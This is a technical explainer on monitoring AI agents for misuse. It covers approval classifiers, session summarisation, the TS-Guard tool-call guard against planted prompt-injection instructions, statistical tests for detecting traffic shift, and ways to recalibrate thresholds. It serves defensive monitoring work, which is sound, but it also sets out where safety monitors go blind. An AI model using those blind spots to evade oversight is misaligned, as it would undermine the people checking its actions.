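The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment favours the classifier in two ways. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not harm their own code or employer. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the test required little judgement about consent, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. A developer may remember asking for a deletion when the transcript has no record of the request. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure.

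Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the kinds of work they did could explain some of the difference.

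### Harm that appears only across many sessions

Sometimes the missing context is the rest of the user's activity. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by generating fake clicks. If each session contains one ordinary click, nothing in the fraudster's sessions would lead a classifier to score them higher than the tester's. Taking the mean or maximum of those scores won't separate the two users, because the evidence is in how the sessions relate to one another.

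Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation for this problem and was using it in October 2024, when it launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A language model first reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens describing the user's intent and any effects on the world. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a level of harm and citations to representative interactions. Human reviewers read the report, then check the cited interactions and a random sample before the company acts against an account.

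In the click-farm example, the first level might record "clicked an advertisement" three hundred times. Only the second level could show that one user had clicked three hundred advertisements on unrelated sites and done nothing else.

Anthropic's reviewers judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, and Sumers and colleagues do not report recall or a false positive rate for detecting misuse. A summary could describe an interaction faithfully and still omit the one detail that would have connected it to other interactions. The second-level reports are harder to check because they involve broader inferences, although the reviewers found them highly reliable in practice.

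The method can also find harms that its instructions don't specifically cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. But a pattern takes time to form, so the method mostly supports warnings and bans after the event. Anthropic uses it alongside classifiers that read single interactions. Tian and colleagues' smaller test of summarisation is consistent with these findings.

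### Separate judgements about the user, the attacker and the call

A single safe-or-unsafe label covers several questions that can have different answers. If a web page tricks an agent into sending out a password file, the tool call is dangerous even though the user did nothing wrong. TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, therefore assesses the user's request, any third-party attack and the tool call separately.

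The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. The reward starts at 1 and falls by 1/3 for each wrong judgement, so a model that blocks the right call but blames the wrong party does not get the full reward. In the training comparisons, rewarding all three judgements gave better results and fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety rating alone.

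The table gives results on single tool calls from three existing collections. Doubtful calls count as unsafe. The first percentage in each cell is recall. The second is the share of safe calls flagged, calculated from the published accuracy, recall and sample sizes.

| Model | AgentHarm: harmful user requests | ASB: harmful tools and planted instructions | AgentDojo: planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
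| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85% / 31% | 8% / 3% | 2% / 1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |

TS-Guard is far better than the chat-style guards at detecting planted instructions and harmful tools, though part of its advantage on ASB may come from training on other subjects in the same collection. AgentHarm is the closest of the three benchmarks to user misuse. On it, the guard models designed for content moderation caught most unsafe calls. TS-Guard caught more, but it also flagged 46% of the safe ones. Some of those may have been harmless steps in harmful tasks, which a misuse classifier would be right to flag, so the 46% doesn't show how often TS-Guard would interrupt innocent users.

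The separate judgements can also help the agent recover. Before a suspicious call runs, a method called TS-Flow gives the agent TS-Guard's full output, and the agent can choose another action. With GPT-4o as the agent, planted instructions in AgentDojo succeeded 56% of the time without protection and 1.2% with TS-Flow. Completion of users' tasks rose from 27% to 43%. Stopping the agent whenever TS-Guard raised an alarm was about as safe, but the agent then completed 21% of users' tasks.

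A further test with a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-14B, compared the full output with the safety rating alone. Planted instructions in ASB succeeded 86.5% of the time without protection, 26% when the agent received only the rating and 7% when it received the full output. Refusals of harmful requests from AgentHarm rose from 42% without protection to 80% with the rating and 95% with the full output. The full output also includes a written analysis, so the split into three judgements may not explain all of the difference.

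TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps, the proposed call and, where available, the tool descriptions. Its three judgements would distinguish a port scan that the user ordered from one that a web page tricked the agent into running. If the user ordered the scan, TS-Guard would still need a record of who owns the network to tell whether the scan was authorised.

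## Detecting that traffic has changed

When an operator starts sending agent traffic to a classifier tuned on chat, no error message warns that the thresholds no longer fit. Reviewers may need weeks to label enough transcripts to measure the new error rates, but the operator can immediately use a two-sample test to compare the unlabelled texts and their scores with older traffic. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A very low probability is evidence of a shift.

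### Tests on classifier outputs

The simplest test compares alarm rates. Suppose the classifier flagged 1.0% of 10,000 requests last month and 1.5% of 10,000 this month. Writing p̄ for the combined rate of 1.25% and n for the size of each sample,

z = (0.015 − 0.010) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) = 0.005 / 0.00157 ≈ 3.2

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 700 comparisons, so the alarm rate has almost certainly changed. The cause could be more misuse, more false alarms or both. The calculation assumes that items are independent, but tool calls from the same session rarely are. At SWE-chat's average session length, 10,000 calls come from only about 90 sessions, so for agents, comparing sessions is safer than comparing individual calls.

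An alarm rate uses only one fact about each score, which is whether it exceeds the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the whole distribution. At every possible score s, it compares the share of old items and the share of new items that score s or less, and its statistic is the largest gap:

D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_old(s)|

D is 0.38 for the bell curves used earlier, which are centred on −5 for benign chat and −4 for benign agent requests. With 100 items in each sample, a D above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level, so 100 items are usually enough to detect the change. Comparing the alarm rates of 0.1% and 1.8% instead would take about 500 items per sample for an 80% chance of detecting it.

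*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several detection methods on deliberately altered image datasets. Overall, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on an image classifier's outputs worked best. They detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, they detected 25% from 100 images and 66% from 10,000.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the KS test to the scores of four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Each simulated stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a different source, and the test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. In 86.8% of the 800 streams, the test raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the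 alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. All the failures were early or false alarms, not missed shifts.

An operator moving from chat to agents should probably expect worse results than these. The old prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful, so there was an obvious reason for the scores to change. One condition hid harmful content in long harmless texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which accidentally left two-thirds of the items with no harmful content. With all four classifiers, the monitor still raised alarms sooner in this condition than it did for paraphrased harmful prompts. The third that remained harmful may explain part of this, but the unfamiliar surrounding text probably contributed.

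### Kernel two-sample tests

A classifier can give very different texts the same score. A chat about gardening and a session of routine file edits might both score 0.02, so no test on the scores could tell them apart. A kernel two-sample test can compare the texts themselves after a language model turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2006), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, introduced the test and developed it further in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Take a large class of smooth functions, average each function over both samples, and find the one whose two averages differ most. That largest difference is the MMD. Its square needs only a similarity function k, known as a kernel:

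MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two old items, y and y′ are two new ones, and E is the average over pairs. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 between two chat requests, 0.5 between two agent requests and 0.4 between a chat request and an agent request, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0. To learn how large MMD² can be by chance, the operator pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split.

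Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to detect customers who query a language model to train a copy of it. They compared windows of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic and set the threshold from benign traffic alone. The test flagged 0.3% of benign windows. It flagged 59% of windows when attackers sent 5% of the queries, 94% when they sent 10%, and all windows when they sent 25%.

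Five per cent of a 1,500-query window is 75 queries. If 0.1% of traffic is misuse, the window holds only one or two harmful requests, too few to change the statistic noticeably. MMD is therefore useful for detecting a change in the bulk of the traffic, such as the arrival of agent work, but it is a poor detector of misuse. A single embedding of a long session can also dilute a short passage, as mean pooling does, so an operator could embed user messages and tool calls separately.

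### A domain classifier

The operator can also train a new classifier to tell old traffic from new. If the two are really the same, it can do no better than guess. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to work by Jerome Friedman in 2003 and give five steps:

1. Label every old item 0 and every new item 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set.
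3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%.

If nothing has changed, accuracy on n test items follows approximately a bell curve with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test items the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% gives z = 3.8. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. For a domain classifier whose true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, tested at significance level α,

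power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. With a true accuracy of 55% and α = 5%, the power is 94% for 1,000 test items but only 41% for 200. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that domain classifiers did badly with 100 images or fewer and caught up with larger samples.

A domain classifier would distinguish chat transcripts from agent transcripts with close to 100% accuracy simply by recognising the format of tool calls, so its score would be useless. Comparing this month's agent traffic with last month's, or comparing only the messages that users typed, is more informative. If the typed messages look alike and the full transcripts do not, the change is probably in the files and program output.

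The domain classifier has an advantage over MMD here because it also scores individual items. The operator can read the transcripts it most confidently labels as new and see what they have in common. The operator can also use the scores to compute importance weights.

### How a large fall in recall can go unnoticed

Suppose that 0.1% of traffic is misuse and recall falls from 90% to 50%. Correct alarms fall from 0.09% of traffic to 0.05%. If the total alarm rate was 1.00%, it is now 0.96%. The number of items needed in each sample for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

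n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.0100 and p₂ = 0.0096, n is about 950,000. At the prevalence of 1 in 10,000 used in the first section, n would be about 97 million. Even those samples would not be enough if the FPR rose by the same small amount as correct alarms fell, because the alarm rate would then stay at 1.00%.

The KS test is also poor at detecting changes in rare harmful requests. When these requests make up 0.1% of traffic, a change in their scores can shift the overall cumulative distribution by at most 0.001, and a gap that small is statistically significant only with about 3.7 million items in each sample.

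Concept shift is even harder to detect, because the correct label changes while the text and its score stay the same. No amount of unlabelled text would reveal it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on systems for decisions such as fraud detection, makes the general point that tests for changes in p(x) can't detect a change in p(y|x).

### The embedding-drift study

Operators sometimes monitor a classifier's average confidence instead, expecting a failing classifier to become less confident. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments on news sites from the embeddings of small Qwen language models, then perturbed the embeddings without changing the classifier.

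A perturbation with σ of about 0.02 cut AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Mean confidence, the average probability the classifier gave its chosen label, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the classifier's wrong answers, 72% had a confidence above 0.8.

The perturbations simulate an update to the embedding model while the comments stay the same, so the study is relevant to what might happen to an activation probe when a developer changes the underlying model. It does not test a move from chat to agents.

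The perturbations were also probably much larger than Sahoo and colleagues state. They describe σ = 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula for random noise adds an independent error of that size in each of 896 dimensions. The total error has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, which means a rotation of about 31°. Sahoo and colleagues report that adding the same small vector to every embedding also brought AUROC close to 50% at the largest setting. This is hard to explain, because it should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking almost unchanged.

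A two-sample test on mean confidence would also have detected the change. Confidence in a choice between two labels lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25. With 2,000 items per sample, the size of the study's test set, a fall of 0.12 in the mean gives a z of at least 15. An operator who only checks whether average confidence still looks high could miss the change. The test would not show that the classifier had become useless, however, which is why Sahoo and colleagues recommend labelled test data with every model update.

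### Seeded test cases

Operators can measure recall directly by sending requests with known labels, called seeded test cases, through the live system. Detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 50% takes 17 harmful cases per sample by the formula above, compared with 950,000 items of ordinary traffic. The approximation is rough for samples this small, so 25 would be safer. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 harmful cases per sample.

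Fixed cases are especially good at revealing changes in the system. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses one to detect unannounced changes to commercial language models. Its method repeatedly sends the same prompt and tests whether the probabilities of the first token in the reply have changed. Since the prompt stays the same, users' behaviour can't have caused any change in those probabilities.

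Retesting a classifier on a fixed set of cases cannot show that users' behaviour has changed. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of chatbot prompts. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new jailbreaks appeared. Retesting it on the first month's jailbreaks would have missed this rise, because the detector would have given the same scores every time.

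Operators therefore need to replace seeded cases regularly. For agents, they could take recent benign transcripts, with the tools and file types that customers now use, and insert a harmful request or series of calls. They could also include harmless cases with alarming vocabulary, such as the tests in the login-bug example, to check the FPR.

Test cases that a team writes by hand may look little like real use. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, compared a hand-made test set with real requests to Microsoft's office assistant, which creates and edits documents as an agent. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no closer than a random reshuffling, the test set scored 0.284. Synthetic requests they generated to match live traffic scored 0.917, partly because the score uses the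 same features they had matched. Quality ratings averaged about 0.3 points lower on the matched set, on a five-point scale, so the hand-made test set had made the product look better than it was. The study did not involve misuse, but hand-written misuse cases could make a classifier look better than it is, too.

The operator can check whether test cases are distinguishable from real traffic by using a domain classifier or by having a language model guess which cases are real. In Levit and colleagues' test, a model guessed correctly 54% of the time without hints and 65% of the time with a list of common giveaways. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains evaluation and deployment transcripts from both chat and agentic coding, and could serve as a template for running the same check on agent sessions.

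### A dashboard for each product surface

Levit and colleagues' system summarises each session with 21 descriptors, such as the user's intent and the length of the request, and adds them up daily for each type of task. Only the descriptors leave the protected environment, so staff can track changes without reading users' text. In the same way, a misuse team could plot alarm rates, score distributions and transcript lengths separately for chat, coding agents and the API.

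Plotting alarm rates separately for agent and chat traffic makes changes easier to detect. Suppose agents account for 10% of requests and their alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, while the rate for chat stays at 1%. The overall rate rises only to 1.1%, and detecting that takes about 163,000 requests per sample. Detecting the change in agent traffic alone takes about 2,300 agent requests per sample.

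Pooling chat and agent traffic can also shift the overall alarm rate when neither product has changed. If the alarm rate stays at 0.1% for chat and 1.8% for agents, the overall rate rises from 0.27% to 0.61% when agents grow from 10% to 30% of traffic.

### Correcting for repeated tests

False detections build up over repeated tests, just as false alarms do over the calls in a session. An operator who tests three surfaces every day at the 5% significance level runs 90 tests in a 30-day month. If the tests are independent and traffic hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false detection that month is 99%.

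The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here each test would need a p-value below 0.05/90 = 0.00056, or a z above about 3.45. The increase from 1.0% to 1.5%, which has a z of 3.2, would no longer count as a detection. The Šidák correction sets the level for each of k tests at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). It is slightly less strict, but the usual argument for it assumes that the tests are independent. Both corrections require the operator to fix the number of tests in advance.

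For a monitor that runs continuously, simulation is often a more practical way to set the alarm level. Leong ran 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those values. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring decisions by language models, runs three detectors together and sets each alarm level so that at most 5% of simulated streams without a shift raise an alarm.

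The simulated streams have to resemble real benign traffic. When Leong replaced the benign prompts with a mixture that included conversations, creative writing and a little code, the KS test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitor that tracked the share of low-confidence predictions raised a false alarm in all 90 runs without drift, because that share was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the test stream. All 90 runs used versions of the same stream, so they count as far fewer than 90 independent failures.

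A sequential test can limit the chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. In the version from *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023), a domain classifier predicts whether each item comes from old or new traffic. A running total grows when the predictions are good and shrinks when they are bad, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 5%. If old and new traffic are the same, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α.

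Small, lasting shifts suit a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up modest deviations that a short window would miss:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

where z_t is the standardised score of item t, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the alarm level. In Leong's simulation, CUSUM detected a shift in 4% of items after about 930 of them, whereas a KS test on windows of 100 needed a shift in about 20%. The simulated scores came from a simple bell curve, and varied benign traffic would probably make both methods less reliable.

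### After an alarm

A detected shift does not necessarily mean more errors. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the team's check for harmful shifts found no cause for concern. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises ordinary shift tests for raising alarms over harmless changes like this, and instead proposes monitoring disagreement between plausible versions of the model.

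An alarm should therefore start an investigation, not automatically change the threshold. The operator should first rule out a fault or an update in the system. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from the model, its tools or its policy as well as from the prompts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise separates changes in the population from changes in how software prepares the model's inputs. If the fixed seeded cases now get different scores, the system has changed. If not, the operator can look for the surface, customer or file type behind the shift.

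Reviewers then need to label some of the new traffic. Rabanser and colleagues recommend starting with the items that the domain classifier most confidently labels as new. In their experiments, this meant labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. The error rate on those items applies only to the most unfamiliar traffic, so reviewers should also label a random sample of alarms. In the first example, 1.5% of 10,000 requests is 150 alarms, few enough for reviewers to read them all. If 140 are false, the FPR is about 1.4%.

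Misses are much harder to find. With misuse at 0.1% and recall at 50%, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain half a missed case on average. Reviewers can find more by concentrating on scores just below the threshold, but they will still overlook misses with very low scores. Language models can add cheap labels to a small human-labelled set. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested this on question answering and found that it gave earlier alarms about rising error rates, with larger gains from more accurate labelling models. On agent transcripts, the gain would depend on whether the labelling model could recognise misuse that the classifier had missed.

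## Importance weighting: making chat data stand in for agent traffic

Most operators hold thousands of labelled chat requests, and importance weighting lets them reuse those labels for agent traffic. A chat item counts for more if agents produce a lot of similar text and for less if they produce little, so the weighted sample has the same mix of texts as agent traffic. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how much of the agents' text also appears in chat.

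### The identity and its conditions

Let g(x) be any number computed from a text, such as 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if not. The importance weight is w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x). Writing E_s for an average over chat and E_t for an average over agent traffic,

E_s[w(x) g(x)] = Σ p_s(x) · [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] · g(x) = Σ p_t(x) g(x) = E_t[g(x)]

The p_s terms cancel, so the weighted chat average equals the agent average.

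Importance weighting requires chat to contain every kind of text that agents produce. If p_s(x) is 0 for some agent text, the weight is undefined and the text drops out of the sum.

Error rates also depend on labels, so importance weighting needs a second condition. For a loss ℓ(x, y), the weighted chat average is Σ p_t(x) p_s(y|x) ℓ(x, y). This equals the average over agent traffic only if p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x), meaning that the same input has the same label probabilities in both settings (covariate shift). A port scan request breaks this condition if explaining the scan in chat is harmless but running it as an agent is forbidden.

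This correction for covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's (2000) *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The weights multiply each example's contribution when fitting a statistical model. They matter most when the model is too simple to fit the data everywhere, because they then determine where it fits best.

### Estimating the weights

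Nobody knows p_s(x) or p_t(x) for text. An operator could estimate each and divide, but *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama et al.) notes that density estimation is hard and that this approach tends to perform poorly. The paper proposes estimating the ratio directly.

One direct method is to choose the function m(x) that minimizes the squared error E_s[(m(x) − w(x))²]. Expanding the square gives E_s[m²] − 2E_s[w·m] plus a constant. By the identity above, E_s[w·m] = E_t[m], so the operator can compute the error, up to that constant, from unlabelled chat and agent texts without knowing w.

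The domain classifier used to detect a shift offers another route. Suppose it trains on n_s chat texts and n_t agent texts, and d(x) is its estimated probability that text x came from an agent. By Bayes' rule,

d(x) / [1 − d(x)] = (n_t/n_s) · p_t(x)/p_s(x), so w(x) = (n_s/n_t) · d(x) / [1 − d(x)]

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) obtained weights this way from logistic regression and random forests. d(x) has to be an accurate probability, not just a good ranking score, because small errors near 1 change the weight a lot. With equal sample sizes, d = 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and d = 0.99 gives a weight of 99.

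### Estimating an error rate: prose and commands

Take 10,000 benign chat items, of which 9,800 are prose and 200 contain commands.

| | Share of chat | Share of agent traffic | Weight | FPR per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 98% | 20% | 0.20/0.98 = 0.204 | 0.1% |
| Commands | 2% | 80% | 0.80/0.02 = 40 | 3% |

The FPR on chat is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 3% = 0.16%. To estimate it for agents, the operator divides the total weight of the flagged items by the total weight of all items:

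FPR_t = Σ w_i · 1[item i flagged] / Σ w_i = 0.20 × 0.1% + 0.80 × 3% = 2.42%

The classifier is therefore about fifteen times as likely to flag a benign agent item as a benign chat item, and the operator learned this without labelling any agent traffic.

A domain classifier would give the same weights. Among 10,000 texts of each kind, 8,000 agent texts and 200 chat texts contain commands, so d = 8,000/8,200 for a text with commands, and the odds d/(1 − d) are 40.

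The estimate is much less precise than 10,000 items would suggest. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 10,000² / (9,800 × 0.204² + 200 × 40²) ≈ 312

The 200 commands carry 80% of the weight, and the classifier flagged only six of them. The estimated agent FPR has a standard error of about one percentage point and a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 5%. Directly labelling about 250 benign agent items would give the same standard error without depending on either condition.

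Recall is even harder to estimate. If the operator has 300 harmful chat items with the same mix of prose and commands, only six contain commands and the effective sample size is about nine.

### Resetting a threshold or a calibration map

To choose a threshold for agent traffic, an operator can sort the benign chat items by score and add up their weights from the top until the sum, as a share of the total weight, reaches the target FPR. In the example, a target of 1% allows 100 of the 10,000 units of weight. Each command has a weight of 40, so if commands have the highest scores, the threshold falls just below the second-highest command, and one mislabelled item could move it substantially.

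Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labelled items it takes to certify that an error rate is below a limit. With a limit of 10% and fifty groups to certify, a group with a true error rate of 5% needs 450 items for an 80% chance of being certified, and a group with a true rate of 9% needs 13,407. These counts are for unweighted items, but they suggest that an effective sample of 312 can only support decisions when the true error rate is far from the limit.

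A calibration map converts scores into probabilities of misuse, and it can be wrong even under pure covariate shift. Suppose 100 chat items score about 0.8. Of these, 90 are prose, with 81 cases of misuse, and 10 contain commands, with two cases. In chat, a score of 0.8 then corresponds to an 83% chance of misuse. With the weights above, the prose items count as 18 items and the command items as 400, so the chance falls to 23%. Each text is as likely to be misuse as before, but a larger share of the texts with this score contain commands. An operator can refit the map by weighting each labelled item in the same way.

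### Retraining with weights

Developers can also retrain the classifier to minimise the weighted loss

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Importance weights determine which errors a small model makes, because it can't fit every example. A large network can often fit all its training data, which leaves no training errors for the weights to trade off.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights had little effect on deep networks trained for long enough. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but networks trained with very different importance weights eventually made similar decisions.

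Theory for simpler networks suggests why. Once a network separates the two classes, it can keep reducing the usual loss by making its scores more extreme. Its boundary gradually approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on the examples' importance weights.

This may matter less for a guard model with a short fine-tuning run. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

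Leaving out examples of one class had a lasting effect, so a developer could build a smaller training set with the right mix instead of weighting a large one. In the prose-and-commands example, the developer would keep all 200 commands but only 50 prose items, which is very little data.

Later work largely confirmed the finding and clarified its limits. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explained it formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended it to methods that keep changing the weights during training. The paper also showed that regularisation does not help if it is too weak to affect accuracy on the training data, which qualifies Byrd and Lipton's result for L2.

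A different loss function can preserve the weights' effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall more slowly as the network becomes more confident. Networks trained with these losses respond better to the weights, even when they fit all their training data. Another option is to stop training early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits. The weighted network learned common and rare classes together by about step 70, while the unweighted one could not tell the rare classes apart until about step 183.

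The most useful result for activation probes comes from Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*. They studied retraining only the last, linear layer of a network, which is much like training a linear probe. Weights still work there if the examples sufficiently outnumber the features, but they need to be stronger than usual. With d features, n examples and a rare class that makes up a share π of the data, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates in their model is

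ρ = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π and δ = d/n

For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight r is 4 and the corrected one is 7. The formula requires δ < 2π, so a probe that reads 4,096 activations and trains on data with 10% misuse would need more than 20,480 examples. These numbers are only a guide, because the derivation assumes bell-curve data and a squared loss.

Most of this evidence concerns weights that depend on an example's class, but moving from chat to agents requires weights that depend on its text. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, cover a broader case in which both class and text can change. They re-estimate the weights as the network trains and report better results than earlier weighting methods, so weighting is still an active research area for large networks.

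### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that a new benign item from the same traffic exceeds with probability at most α, even when the sample is small. Given n benign items, the operator assigns a probability of 1/(n + 1) to each of their scores and the remaining 1/(n + 1) to infinity, which stands for the unknown score of the next item. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this distribution.

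Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift by replacing the equal probabilities with weighted ones. For a new item x,

probability on score i = w(x_i) / [Σ w(x_j) + w(x)]

probability on infinity = w(x) / [Σ w(x_j) + w(x)]

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tests weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. A simulated shift reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 82.2%. Weighting restored it to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones, but coverage varied more between repetitions because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

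A misuse classifier can satisfy the guarantee by never flagging some kinds of input. In the prose-and-commands example, a new command has a weight of 40, so the probability on infinity is 40/10,040, or 0.4%. If the target FPR is 0.1%, the threshold for that command is infinite and the classifier never flags it. The guarantee holds because commands then produce no false positives, but the classifier misses all misuse that involves commands.

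The weights also have to be accurate, and estimating them can make error guarantees much harder to obtain. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for systems that answer only when confident. It certifies that errors stay below a limit while the system still answers a required share of queries. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued a certificate in 583 with exact weights but only eight with estimated ones. None of the certificates was wrong. On a real shift in question-answering data, the procedure did not issue any certificates.

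In one family of their simulations, the overall effective sample size was almost uncorrelated with the number of labels needed (a rank correlation of 0.03). When the effective sample size was computed only on the items that the system answered, the correlation was 0.94. For a misuse classifier, the equivalent items would be the ones it flags, and in the example their effective sample size is about six.

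The standard method assumes that the target traffic does not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. Attackers who rewrite their requests in response to a new threshold would violate this assumption.

### Agent text with no counterpart in chat

Suppose that half of agent traffic is tool results of a kind that never appears in chat, while 10% is prose and 40% contains commands. The weights for prose and commands halve to 0.102 and 20. After the operator divides by the total weight, the estimated FPR is still 2.42% and the effective sample size is still 312, but both describe only the half of the traffic made up of prose and commands. If the classifier flags 10% of benign tool results, the true FPR across all agent traffic is 6.2%.

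The average weight over chat, before normalisation, can reveal the gap. It equals the share of agent traffic that chat covers, so it should be 1 if chat covers all of it. Here it is 0.98 × 0.102 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5, so chat covers only half. The check is less reliable with estimated weights, so the operator should also read the agent texts that the domain classifier identifies as agent traffic with near certainty. No weighting of chat can represent these texts, so the operator has to label a sample of them.

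### Embeddings that separate the sources

A domain classifier that uses rich embeddings may separate chat from agent text almost perfectly. It then assigns d ≈ 0 to every chat item, so all the weights are close to zero.

Leong found that importance weighting failed for three safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and a third. After a detected shift, the system estimated weights for 300 benign prompts from the classifiers' own embeddings and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. Essentially every weight came out at 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did almost nothing. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but here resulted from the weights being equal.

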